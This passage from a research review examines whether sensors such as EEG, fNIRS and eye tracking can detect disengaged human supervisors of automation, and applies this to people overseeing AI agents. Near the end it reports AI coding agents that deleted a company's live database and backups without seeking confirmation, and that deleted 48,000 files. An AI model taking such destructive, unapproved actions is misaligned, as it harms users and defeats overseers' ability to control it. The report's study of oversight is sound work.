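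A real monitor could do better than 54%. It could combine predictions over a few minutes instead of relying on two seconds of data, which would help unless the model kept making the same mistake. It could also use unlabelled recordings to adjust for changes in the signal, which no competitor did with the recordings from the third day. In other ways, though, the conditions were as good as an employer could hope for, with a 64-electrode cap, a laboratory and two earlier sessions from the same person doing the same task.

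Results for new people are similar. *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (2025) used recordings from 21 people who wore an EEG headband in a driving simulator and rated their mental load every ten seconds. The best model put new people's load in the correct one of three levels 62.7% of the time. Because the tasks and labels were different, this doesn't show that a new person is easier to classify than a familiar one a week later. According to the survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), such results are hard to compare because the field lacks standard tests.

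The measurements can also become less reliable when the task changes. *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* (Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that models trained to recognise workload in one task do not work well in others. Body signals have a similar problem. *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) found that drivers' breathing depth depended on the kind of mental task they were doing. An employer who calibrated a monitor with mental arithmetic might therefore misjudge someone reading code.

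### What personal calibration can and can't fix

The obvious response is to calibrate the monitor for each person, most simply by comparing readings with that person's usual range. In the experiment with 21 takeovers per driver, Wang and colleagues found that individual differences affected every measure, skin conductance most and takeover quality least. A raw skin conductance reading therefore depends heavily on who is driving and is little help in predicting how well they will take over. Deng and colleagues also recommend adjusting for differences between drivers before using the signals to estimate readiness.

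A more ambitious approach is to train the model on labelled recordings from the person it will monitor. The fNIRS comparison described earlier suggests that this helps a lot with telling mental arithmetic from rest, but hardly at all with telling levels of memory load apart. In the EEG competition, a model trained on two sessions of a person's data could still be wrong almost half the time a week later. Recording those sessions is also a burden. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which presents a method designed to work on new people, calls individual calibration "tedious" and a severe obstacle to using EEG widely. The paper tests its method on air traffic controllers, among others.

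To predict bad takeovers, a personal model would also need examples of them from that person. If a driver gets one request a week and handles 999 out of 1,000 well, the first example will take about 19 years to appear, on average. Calibration can therefore establish what is normal for someone long before there is enough data to show what that person's failures look like, and many departures from normal, such as those caused by a cold, a new medicine or a bad night's sleep, won't lead to a failure.

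Mostafavi and colleagues propose a system that learns from ordinary takeovers. It would store each takeover with details of the driver, the task and the traffic, then use the most similar past cases to set the next time budget. If the driver then took two seconds longer than in the matching case, the system would add two seconds to the stored budget. The researchers are still testing it, and its first version uses no body signals.

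## Which kinds of disengagement do the signals miss or confuse?

The takeover model by Du and colleagues missed nearly two-thirds of bad takeovers. One reason may be that people become unready in different ways, some of which shift the same sensor's reading in opposite directions, while others barely change it.

Dehais and colleagues place these conditions on two scales, task engagement and arousal. People perform best in the middle of both. Outside that middle range, they may let their minds wander, give up, persist with a failing plan, or fail to see or hear something unexpected.

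### Daydreaming, giving up, persisting and not noticing

In mind wandering, engagement and arousal are both low. A driver might miss his exit and realise he remembers nothing of the last few miles. The proposed signs include changes in blinking and in how long the eyes rest on one spot. Activity should also fall in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), which keeps track of information needed for the current task, and rise in the default mode network, a group of brain areas active during spontaneous thought. That network includes the middle of the prefrontal cortex, so the two changes might cancel out if a monitor averaged readings across the forehead. A workload score would probably be low, as it would be for an attentive driver on an empty road.

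Effort withdrawal combines low engagement with high arousal. People put in less effort when they think they are unlikely to succeed, as when a student guesses the last ten exam answers with her heart pounding. Some abandon the goal, while others accept a lower standard. The proposed signs are a drop in DLPFC activity and a heart rate that suggests stress. If the workload score came from prefrontal activity, it would fall just as if the exam had become easier.

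Perseveration, as in the flight crew pressing on with a hopeless landing, involves high engagement. Someone who keeps typing the same wrong password, harder each time, is an everyday example. Dehais and colleagues again propose a drop in DLPFC activity, along with changes in gaze, as signs of it. A score based on effort would be high and could make perseveration look like commitment.

Inattentional blindness and deafness are failures to notice something that is in plain view or loud enough to hear. A cook following a complicated recipe, for example, may not hear the oven timer. She would have a high workload score, but so would an equally busy cook who heard it. Greater mental capacity doesn't seem to protect people, since those with better working memory were just as likely to miss an unexpected event in the studies that Dehais and colleagues cite.

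Their explanation is that the brain suppresses information unrelated to the current goal. One network holds attention on the task and another redirects it to surprises, and under heavy demand, stress or fatigue the first can dominate. A possible sign is reduced activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that helps redirect attention. Forehead sensors don't cover this area, and the insula, which is also involved, is too deep for fNIRS to measure well.

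The framework helps explain why "disengaged" is too vague, but Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that it is conceptual. Their paper is a review and does not test whether a device could tell the states apart. They also propose reduced DLPFC activity as a sign of mind wandering, effort withdrawal and perseveration, so a low reading could come from someone who is barely engaged or far too engaged.

### Why boredom and panic can look alike

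The same low reading of prefrontal activity can come from too little arousal or too much, because the activity follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as arousal increases. Prefrontal neurons depend on dopamine, which is involved in reward, and noradrenaline, which is involved in arousal. They fire less when the level of either chemical is too low, as may happen during hours of dull monitoring, or too high, as may happen in an emergency.

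High levels of these chemicals also activate deeper brain areas that trigger habits. Habits are fast, which helps in a familiar emergency, but in a new one they can make someone repeat a well-practised action that doesn't suit the situation.

Dehais and colleagues cite an experiment at the upper end of the curve. Participants did a 7-back version of the n-back memory task, which was too hard for them, and activity in the right DLPFC fell as their performance got worse. A monitor designed on the assumption that activity keeps rising with difficulty would have indicated that the task had become easier.

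Blinking may also fail to distinguish people who have too much to do from people who have too little. In *Characterizing alterations in attention networks under high mental workload*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 male students a demanding task that combined memory with naming colours. Afterwards, the students blinked more and rated themselves as more stressed, but also as more bored and more prone to mind wandering. The study had no comparison group with an easy task, so some of the change may have come from spending longer in the laboratory. People who have too little to do can also blink more when their minds wander.

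### Watching a drone fly itself

At ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, Jonas Gouraud, Arnaud Delorme and Bruno Berberian studied mind wandering in people supervising automation. In three experiments, volunteers watched a simulated drone steer around obstacles. They clicked one button to acknowledge each manoeuvre and another if the drone was about to hit something. About every two minutes, when prompted on a second screen, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task, something related to it (such as their own performance) or something unrelated (such as lunch).

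In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (2018), 17 people spent one 45-minute session steering a drone around obstacles and another supervising an autopilot that did so. When prompted, they reported thoughts unrelated to the task about half the time. This share stayed fairly steady when they steered but rose in the second half of the session when they supervised. Since both sessions were equally long and required similar numbers of clicks, tiredness alone can't explain the rise.

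Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may explain it. The autopilot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session, so people may have decided it didn't need them. The researchers tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), where 16 people supervised one autopilot that chose the wrong way about 7% of the time and another that did so 40% of the time. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 for the better autopilot and 2.9 for the worse one, but people's minds wandered about equally often with both. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

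This counts against the complacency explanation, though the participants were novices and complacency may take months to develop. The researchers also suggest that people disengage when they no longer feel in control, which could happen with a good or a bad autopilot.

In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* (2021), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian added EEG and asked people to press a key whenever they heard a beep. They analysed two EEG responses to sound in 15 of the 18 participants. N1, a dip about a fifth of a second after the sound, is associated with perceiving it. P3, a later peak, is associated with processing it.

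The table shows how the signals differed between focused attention and thoughts unrelated to the task. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation. In the first experiment, "focused" also includes thoughts related to the task.

| Signal | Participants | Focused | Unrelated thoughts | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil width | 17 | 5.05 mm | 4.90 mm | Not reported |
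| Pupil width | 16 | 3.93 mm | 3.75 mm | 0.30 |
| Blinks per second | 16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| N1 response to a beep | 15 | −9.4 μV | −6.1 μV | 0.36 |
| Alpha power at the back of the head | 15 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 0.27 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. If people were focused half the time and N1 followed a bell curve of the same width in both states, an effect size of 0.36 would mean that the best possible cut-off classified about 57% of moments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Blinking did not differ significantly in the 17-person experiment. Other researchers have found larger pupils during mind wandering, and some have found another inverted U, in which performance is poor when pupils are either very small or very large.

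Unexpectedly, P3 was larger when people were thinking about something related to the task than when they were focused on it. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that focused people were concentrating on the drone and paying less attention to the beeps. If so, a monitor that used P3 as a general measure of attention would have given lower attention scores to the people who were watching the drone most closely.

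Mind wandering also didn't measurably slow people's responses to the beeps, and they answered nearly all of them. This shows that detecting a daydream is different from detecting an overseer who can't respond. Daydreaming supervisors may still be unsafe, because working out why an autopilot has gone wrong is much harder than pressing a key. The labels are also uncertain because they depend on people noticing and admitting where their minds were. Some may report mind wandering because they have just made a mistake, so the researchers did not tie the questions to events in the drone task.

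### Looking without seeing, and checking without checking

Eye tracking can show that someone has not looked at a hazard, but it can't show that they have understood one they looked at. A driver at a junction can look straight at a motorcyclist and still pull out in front of him. An eye tracker would record a fixation on the motorcyclist, and a monitor might count the hazard as seen. In both drone experiments that used eye tracking, people's fixations lasted about as long when their minds were wandering as when they were focused, and their eyes moved between points about as often.

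A brain response to the hazard itself would be better evidence, but researchers measure both N1 and the P3b response to brake lights by averaging over many events, so neither can show whether someone has missed a particular one.

Automation complacency is even harder to detect because it depends on the system being monitored as well as on what the person does. Glancing at a gauge once every ten minutes may be sensible if the gauge has never been wrong and a fault would take an hour to matter, but it is complacent if a fault could become dangerous in two minutes. A sensor would record the same behaviour in both cases. Gouraud and colleagues note that complacency can even be a strategy, in which people save effort on a reliable system so they can put more into something else.

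An eye tracker can detect when complacent people look at the right gauge too rarely, once someone has worked out how often they should look. It is much less useful when people look often enough but check superficially. For example, an overseer might open every file that an AI agent has changed and scroll to the end without considering whether the changes are right. The overseer's gaze would look like that of a careful but fast reader.

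There is little physiological evidence on complacency itself. In the experiment with the two autopilots, the researchers changed how much people trusted the automation but compared eye measurements between states of attention, not between levels of trust. People who trusted an automated car had less prefrontal activity during hazards, but trust is complacent only if the automation isn't reliable enough to justify it.

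*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review of how the brain detects errors, describes a weaker brain response to feedback as another possible sign of disengagement. People who were estimating lengths of time responded less to feedback on their accuracy when their minds were wandering. The review links this to the out-of-the-loop problem, which seems premature because the participants were getting feedback on their own estimates, not checking a machine's work, and a person can be complacent without daydreaming.

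### Is there one thing called workload?

So far, "a workload score" has meant a single number that rises as a task becomes more demanding. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single number can represent workload. In the study, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while looking for threats, watching for changes on a display, or doing both. The researchers recorded EEG, fNIRS, heart activity, blood flow in the brain and eye movements, and asked people how hard they were working.

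Many of the measures responded to the tasks, and each gave consistent results when repeated. But people who scored high on one measure didn't tend to score high on the others, as they should if all the measures reflected one general workload. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a hidden quantity behind several measurements, and found no general workload factor. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), reported that each factor was linked to only one type of sensor.

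The sensors also responded to different kinds of demand. Watching for changes raised theta activity and prefrontal oxygen more than looking for threats did. Doing both tasks at once left those two measures about the same but shortened people's fixations. Whether the double task appears to increase workload therefore depends on which sensor is used. Averaging the sensors wouldn't solve this, because adding a second eye measure would change the average even if nothing about the person had changed.

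Despite this result, an engineer can still use an individual measure such as fixation length to compare two displays. The measures might also correlate more strongly within one person over time than between people, since one person may respond to effort mainly with a faster heartbeat and another mainly with more theta activity. Matthews and colleagues looked at how much each measure changed between easy and hard conditions, and found that heart rate variability and prefrontal oxygen seemed to share an "effort" factor. But they advise caution in applying several measures to an individual operator, which an overseer monitor would have to do.

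### More sensors and more context

Researchers who build monitors reasonably reply that nobody should rely on one sensor. Idesis and colleagues argue that combining sensors makes up for the weaknesses of each. For example, a fall in prefrontal activity might mean mind wandering if the heartbeat is slow, but effort withdrawal if it is racing. Dehais and colleagues would add context, such as the time of day, how long the person has been working, which controls they have used and what the system is doing.

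*Objective Assessment of Cognitive Workload in Surgery*, a systematic review, found that measurements detected changes in workload more often when researchers used more than one type of sensor. But detecting a change more often doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, calls the ability to detect a change sensitivity and the ability to identify its source diagnosticity. For example, a racing heart with low prefrontal activity would fit perseveration as well as effort withdrawal, and a slow heart with low prefrontal activity would fit a skilled driver on an easy road.

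In *Estimating Systemic Cognitive States from a Mixture of Physiological and Brain Signals*, Scheutz, Aeron and colleagues tried a more complete combination of measurements: fNIRS, EEG, gaze, skin conductance, breathing and blood pressure. They recorded these from people in a driving simulator and trained software to recognise five states, including mind wandering and distraction. They describe the software's success on new people as modest, and suggest that it needs information about the task and surroundings.

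Even that result is hard to interpret. The researchers counted the first three minutes, when the road was quiet and drivers had nothing else to do, as mind wandering, without asking drivers what they were thinking about. Software could do well by recognising an easy road, or the start of a session, when a new driver may be paying close attention. Among the earlier studies that Scheutz and colleagues review, one found that adding fNIRS to EEG barely improved estimates of workload, while others found that combining body signals with steering or pedal data helped to detect distraction.

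Combining measures helped in the experiment with 150 people. Seven measures together explained about 40% of the differences in how accurately people noticed changes on the display. Four were self-ratings, and the three physiological measures added about 8 percentage points to what the ratings explained. However, none of the physiological measures was related to how well people spotted threats. An overseer whose job depends on the self-ratings also has a reason to distort them.

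Context is often more informative than another body sensor, as the takeover models showed, but some contextual measures are less reliable than they seem. Time on task is one example, because the pattern of unrelated thoughts over time differed across the three drone experiments. These thoughts rose over time only under automation in one experiment, rose towards the end with both autopilots in another, and peaked in the second quarter of the EEG session in the third.

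The most useful information for detecting inattentional blindness would be that a hazard is present. A car that has detected a pedestrian can also detect that the driver isn't braking, without measuring his brain activity, but it can then also brake by itself. In a silent failure, neither the car nor the monitor detects that there is anything for the driver to miss.

The table rates each state by whether researchers have shown that sensors can identify it in an individual. "Partly" means sensors can identify only some cases, or the evidence is mainly average differences.

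| State | What the evidence supports | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away, or eyes closed for a long time | A camera records it directly | Detectable |
| Drowsiness | Eyelids, heart, skin and breathing all help, but accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions | Partly detectable |
| Mind wandering | Small average changes in pupils, blinks and EEG | Partly detectable |
| Effort withdrawal | Prefrontal activity falls when a task is far too hard, but also for other reasons | Partly detectable |
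| Perseveration | Proposed signs that overlap with those of other states | Not shown to be detectable |
| Inattentional blindness and deafness | Proposed brain markers, but no reliable reading for a single missed event | Not shown to be detectable |
| Complacency, with too few checks | Gaze can reveal it if the right rate of checking is known | Partly detectable |
| Complacency, with shallow checks | No specific bodily sign | Not shown to be detectable |

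## Has monitoring been shown to keep supervisors in the loop?

A sensor that only partly detects disengagement can still be useful if acting on its readings helps and mistakes do little harm. Researchers have therefore tried connecting sensors to the automation. In this setup, called closed-loop adaptive automation, a computer estimates the supervisor's state, changes the work accordingly, and then estimates the state again.

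If the supervisor seems disengaged, the computer can hand back a task, raise an alert or change the display, for example by highlighting something the supervisor hasn't looked at. If the supervisor seems overloaded, the computer can take over a task or hide unimportant information.

### Switching tasks by EEG

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) describes the early NASA feedback loop that produced the engagement index. The loop was built to find the best EEG formula for deciding when to switch a task between person and machine. Under negative feedback, the computer gave people more to do when their engagement fell and less when it rose, so a good index should have stayed fairly steady. Under positive feedback, the computer did the reverse, so a good index should have swung widely. The engagement index came closest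 to this pattern. This shows that the index responds to whether a person or a machine is doing the task, but not that the switching makes anyone a better supervisor.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested whether using EEG to decide when a computer takes over a task improves performance. Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while they counted high-pitched tones, and the computer took over the joystick task from time to time. For 12 students, an engagement index calculated from their own EEG triggered the switches. Another 12 were "yoked", meaning that each got switches at the same times as a student in the first group. The remaining 12 got a similar number of switches at random times.

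The average tracking error was 8.6 for students whose own EEG controlled the switches between manual and automatic work, 11.1 for the yoked students and 10.5 for those with random switches. The first group also rated their workload at 64, compared with about 88 in the other two. All three groups switched between manual and automatic work, so the timing of the switches seems to have mattered, although the difference in tracking was only just statistically significant. The students were also steering a circle by hand, which is very different from noticing that a machine has gone wrong.

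*Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) cites an earlier experiment in which adaptive switching improved performance only when workload was very low or very high. This is mildly encouraging for supervisors, who often have very little to do.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) came closer to testing supervision. Students did the joystick task, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and monitored four gauges. When a gauge went out of range, a red light normally came on and the computer corrected the problem. Sometimes the light stayed off, and the student had ten seconds to notice the problem and press a key. These silent failures were a good test of whether the student was still in the loop.

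Students whose own EEG switched the joystick task caught 87% of these failures, while yoked students caught 77%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 36 students and widely varying results, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. EEG control seemed to help students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Among yoked students, those prone to complacency remembered less about the other displays than the less complacent students did. Among students whose own EEG controlled the switching, the two groups remembered about the same amount.

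### Fourteen air traffic controllers

Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a loop on 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy. The controllers supervised simulated traffic based on real data from Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. At the high automation setting, the computer ran the traffic and resolved most problems, so the controllers mainly watched. At the low setting, they accepted incoming aircraft and gave speed and altitude instructions by hand. The computer also highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at recently, asked them questions about the traffic and enlarged the area they were responsible for.

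Each controller did one scenario with high automation throughout and one in which the computer used their EEG to choose the automation setting every five minutes. The order was random, which should have balanced out the effects of practice or tiredness.

| Measure | High automation throughout | Adaptive automation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 | Yes |
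| Time classed as low vigilance | About 60% | 39% | Yes |
| Time until first look at a new aircraft | 4–5 s | About 4 s | Yes |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 | No |
| Self-rated mind wandering | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | No |
| Ability to catch a problem | Not measured | Not measured | – |

Between the first and last five minutes of each scenario, the vigilance score fell by 21% with adaptive automation and by 50% without it.

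The gaze results are harder to interpret. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive scenario, but not necessarily because they were more vigilant. In the low setting, they had to accept each aircraft by hand, and the computer highlighted any they neglected. The researchers took the lower number of fixations as a sign that controllers were looking more carefully, but acknowledged that a higher number could have meant more active monitoring. The number of fixations is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improved.

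The abstract lists performance among the results that confirmed the benefit, but the researchers explain in the discussion that they couldn't measure performance, because controllers had no manual actions to take when the automation was in full control. The experiment therefore can't show whether a controller would have noticed a conflict between two aircraft sooner.

### What the vigilance score measured

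The computer learned to recognise each controller's vigilance from a 15-minute calibration run with high automation. It treated the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. To strengthen the contrast, the researchers asked two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes and none afterwards.

The labels therefore came from time on task, not from missed conflicts. A score of 0.51 means roughly that a controller's EEG was halfway between how it looked at the start and at the end of the calibration run. People tend to become less vigilant during dull work, so the labels are reasonable guesses. But EEG can also change over 15 minutes because the electrodes' contact with the scalp changes, and the computer may partly have learned to recognise someone answering questions.

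The same score both triggered the change in automation and measured whether the change had worked. This is a problem because manual work can alter EEG by itself. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, EEG distinguished people doing tasks from people monitoring automation with 76% accuracy. A controller who resumed manual work could therefore score higher without getting better at noticing what the computer had missed.

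Hand movements could have had the same effect. The vigilance score used alpha activity from several electrodes, two of them near the brain areas that control the hands. Moving a hand tends to reduce alpha activity there, which would probably have counted as more vigilance. In a companion study, some of the same researchers left out these two electrodes because hand movements could distort the results. The controllers in the adaptive scenario may therefore have seemed more vigilant partly because they used the mouse more.

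Two experiments still give good reason to expect that manual work helps. In the experiment that distinguished active work from monitoring, people who only monitored scored about half as well on tests of situation awareness. The ONERA drone experiment that compared steering with supervising an autopilot also suggests that manual work helps. Neither result shows that EEG can be used to choose the right moment to hand work back.

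### The companion study

In the companion study, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), thirteen students twice spent ten minutes pressing a key whenever a red circle appeared. They reacted more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first, so the researchers labelled the ninth minute low vigilance and the first high vigilance. These labels are better than the controllers' because a measured change in behaviour supports them.

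The vigilance index had a correlation of only −0.24 with reaction time, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how quickly people responded, even in a task as simple as pressing a key.

The researchers then analysed data from ten controllers and reported accuracy of up to 84% in telling high vigilance from low. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because the data came from the same experiment. The researchers again labelled the training data by time on task. The 84% is also the accuracy at the best possible cut-off, which researchers can identify only after they know the right answers.

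Two electrodes worked nearly as well as the full set in some tests, with performance losses of 4% to 17% for the controllers. A controller might tolerate two electrodes during a shift, but the researchers warn that such a simple system may be more prone to error when mental state changes in other ways, such as under a higher workload.

### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test whether EEG improves the timing by repeating the controller experiment with yoked switches, as Prinzel and colleagues did with the joystick. Some controllers would get work back when their own EEG indicated low vigilance, and others would get it back at times set by a colleague's EEG. Both groups would do the same amount of manual work. Di Flumeri and colleagues suggest a version with random switching, which they expect would help less, but they didn't run it.

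The experiment would also need an outcome measured without EEG. Near the end, the researchers could put every controller on high automation, let the computer silently miss a conflict and time how long the controller takes to notice. Using the same setting for everyone would prevent the extra alerts at the low setting from giving some controllers an advantage. If controllers whose own EEG had set their automation level noticed sooner, the sensor would have helped. If both groups did equally well, and better than people who had only watched, the benefit would have come from the manual work.

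Such a test would need far more than 14 people, since each controller can be properly surprised only once or twice.

### Helping people who have too much to do

In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested a system designed to respond to overload rather than disengagement. The 12 participants were student air traffic controllers in Toulouse nearing the end of three years of training. When EEG indicated a high workload, the display hid irrelevant aircraft, showed only critical alarms and highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio.

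The help came on more often when traffic was heavy, as intended, and the students handled aircraft faster when it was available. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Unlike the experiment in Italy, this one measured performance, but it compared the help only with no help, and hiding irrelevant aircraft might speed up anyone's work, whatever their EEG shows. The researchers argue that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do, which is plausible, but they didn't test permanent or randomly timed help.

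This experiment is also only indirect evidence about disengagement, because a system that relieves busy people needs to detect effort, not the lack of effort that would show when to re-engage an idle person. Giving that person more work could make matters worse if they have given up rather than become bored.

### A better brain reading and more errors

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of help in one system, using fNIRS instead of EEG. Eight pilots worked through a helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality while software classified their working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or optimal. A language model then adjusted its guidance, giving underloaded pilots more detail in a mix of voice, text and pictures, and overloaded pilots mainly simple visual cues.

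Each pilot also did the task under two other conditions, one with only the checklist and basic error alerts and one with guidance in a randomly chosen form. The two air traffic experiments had no control like the random condition.

Working memory was in the "optimal" state more often with adaptive guidance than in either other condition. Attention did not differ between conditions, and perception was optimal most often with random guidance. The software updated its readings ten times a second, and the analysis seems to have treated them as largely independent measurements. That makes the differences look far more certain than data from eight pilots can justify, especially since some of the fNIRS data from two pilots were unusable.

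The pilots made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone, and about as many errors as with random guidance. They didn't finish significantly faster, although the abstract reports shorter completion times. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance made the pilots complacent. They also found that the language model confused attention problems with perception problems, so its advice may not have suited the pilot's state even when the fNIRS reading was right.

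The pilots made more mistakes even though their working memory looked better on the monitor, which is a clear warning against judging success by a brain score. However, the study included only eight pilots, and they were doing a checklist themselves rather than supervising a machine.

### Manual work on a schedule

A simpler alternative, which needs no sensor, is to give the human manual control at set times. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which both pilots and non-pilots missed fewer failures after a temporary return to manual control. Repeated manual periods had a more lasting effect. This is better evidence about keeping supervisors in the loop than a higher EEG score, because the researchers counted missed failures.

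In another experiment that Prinzel and colleagues describe, nine people tracked a target more accurately when control changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 30 or 60 seconds, but they found the work harder.

Letting people choose when to automate a task may not be a good substitute for monitoring them. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, students could press a key to automate the joystick task for ten seconds. They rated their workload at 73, compared with 61 for students who got the same breaks without having to decide when to take them, and they managed the fuel less well. Judging when they needed help seems to have become another task. A disengaged supervisor would also have to notice that they were disengaged.

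A sensor should therefore have to do better than a timetable or simple rules, such as limiting how many decisions an organisation sends to one reviewer. It could do so by sparing alert people unnecessary interruptions, or by catching someone who disengages unusually early. The joystick experiment suggests that this is possible, as does the test with silent failures, though that test is too small to confirm it.

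Any of these methods can also hand back work at a bad moment. For a controller who isn't paying attention, an unexpected return to manual control is much like a takeover request, and the controller needs time to work out where the aircraft are and what the computer was about to do. It would be safer to hand back routine instructions to a few aircraft first and let the computer keep preventing collisions until the controller has caught up.

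## Where does the comparison between a driver and an AI overseer break down?

A driver or an air traffic controller who takes over from automation has to do the work by hand, whereas an AI overseer usually only has to notice the agent's mistake, such as an error in a file, and then stop or correct the agent.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding a bad output and deciding whether to overrule it. Synergy means the person and the system do better together than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave good outputs alone. The takeover experiments tested handover, but overseeing an AI agent is mostly error detection, and someone who is ready to take over can still be very bad at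 detecting errors.

The table compares the assumptions behind the driving research with the work of an AI overseer.

| Assumption | Driver of a conditionally automated car | Overseer of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Take over the driving | Spot a mistake, then stop or correct the agent |
| Warning | The car announces most of its limits | Mistakes usually arrive unannounced |
| Time to act | Usually seconds | From a few seconds to days |
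| Where to look | The road and the mirrors | Text, code or logs, sometimes from several agents |
| What the problem looks like | A visible hazard | Often the same as ordinary output |
| Skill | Driving, usually after years of practice | Whatever the agent is doing, which the overseer may not know well |
| Typical strain | Too little to do | Too little or too much |
| Cost of pausing | High at speed | Often low |
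| Failures to learn from | Researchers can stage them | Many go unnoticed |

### Three kinds of timing

In 2026, an AI programming agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had run into a login problem in a test copy of the company's system. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume that also held the live database and its backups, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that the deletion took nine seconds and the agent never asked for confirmation. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing.

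If the agent had needed approval for every command, it would have had to wait for the overseer's answer before deleting the volume. She could have approved the deletion after two seconds or spent ten minutes checking what the volume contained. A slow sensor would be usable in this case, because software could hold her answer until the reading arrived. If each reading took 30 seconds, holding every command in a session of 1,000 would add more than eight hours. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public platform were irreversible. At that rate, holding only the irreversible commands would add about four minutes. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic had its own model classify the actions and couldn't always see their effects.

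Measuring how the overseer's attention drifts over minutes would also help. Once it had faded, the software could hold dangerous requests until she had taken a break. But neither kind of measurement would help if the request looked harmless. The agent would have asked to delete a volume in the test copy, and an alert overseer who didn't know what else the volume held might well have agreed.

The timing is much tighter if the agent acts while she watches, as it did at PocketOS. Suppose the nine seconds start when the command appears on her screen. If she takes three seconds to read it, three to realise what it will do and one to press stop, she has two seconds to spare. This assumes that she is looking at the right line and that stopping the agent cancels a deletion already under way, which it might not. An EEG reading based on three seconds of data would take longer than the two seconds she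 has left, and an fNIRS signal might still be building when the database was deleted. Gaze tracking is fast enough, and software could pause the agent whenever she looked away, but that would not help if she was already watching.

Some failures are slower. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, a monitor that took 30 seconds to detect a lapse and pause the agent would have saved about 70% of them.

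A drift measure could do better in both cases, but only if the overseer's attention faded early enough for the software to pause the agent before it reached the dangerous command. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, according to Anthropic. Even a slow sensor could track a gradual decline in attention over that time.

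Someone who reviews the work afterwards might open the log the next morning, long after the database was deleted, so no sensor on the reviewer could have prevented the deletion. Crane was still waiting for a clear answer about recovery more than 30 hours after the deletion, and his company fell back on a three-month-old backup, although the hosting company, Railway, says it later restored the data.

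Review can catch mistakes in time if they do harm slowly, such as a bug in software that the company hasn't released yet. A drift measure could be quite useful here, because software could mark the pages that the reviewer read after his attention faded and send them to a colleague. The software could also correct for the sensor's delay afterward. At a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 30-second delay is about 120 words, so even fNIRS could point to roughly the right paragraph.

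### Mistakes that look like ordinary work

The closest an AI agent comes to a takeover request is stopping to ask a question. In an analysis of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

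These questions are less urgent than a takeover request because the agent waits for the answer. Like a takeover request, though, they depend on the system recognising the problem first. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The PocketOS agent should have asked before deleting anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour isn't always reliable, but this one fits what happened.

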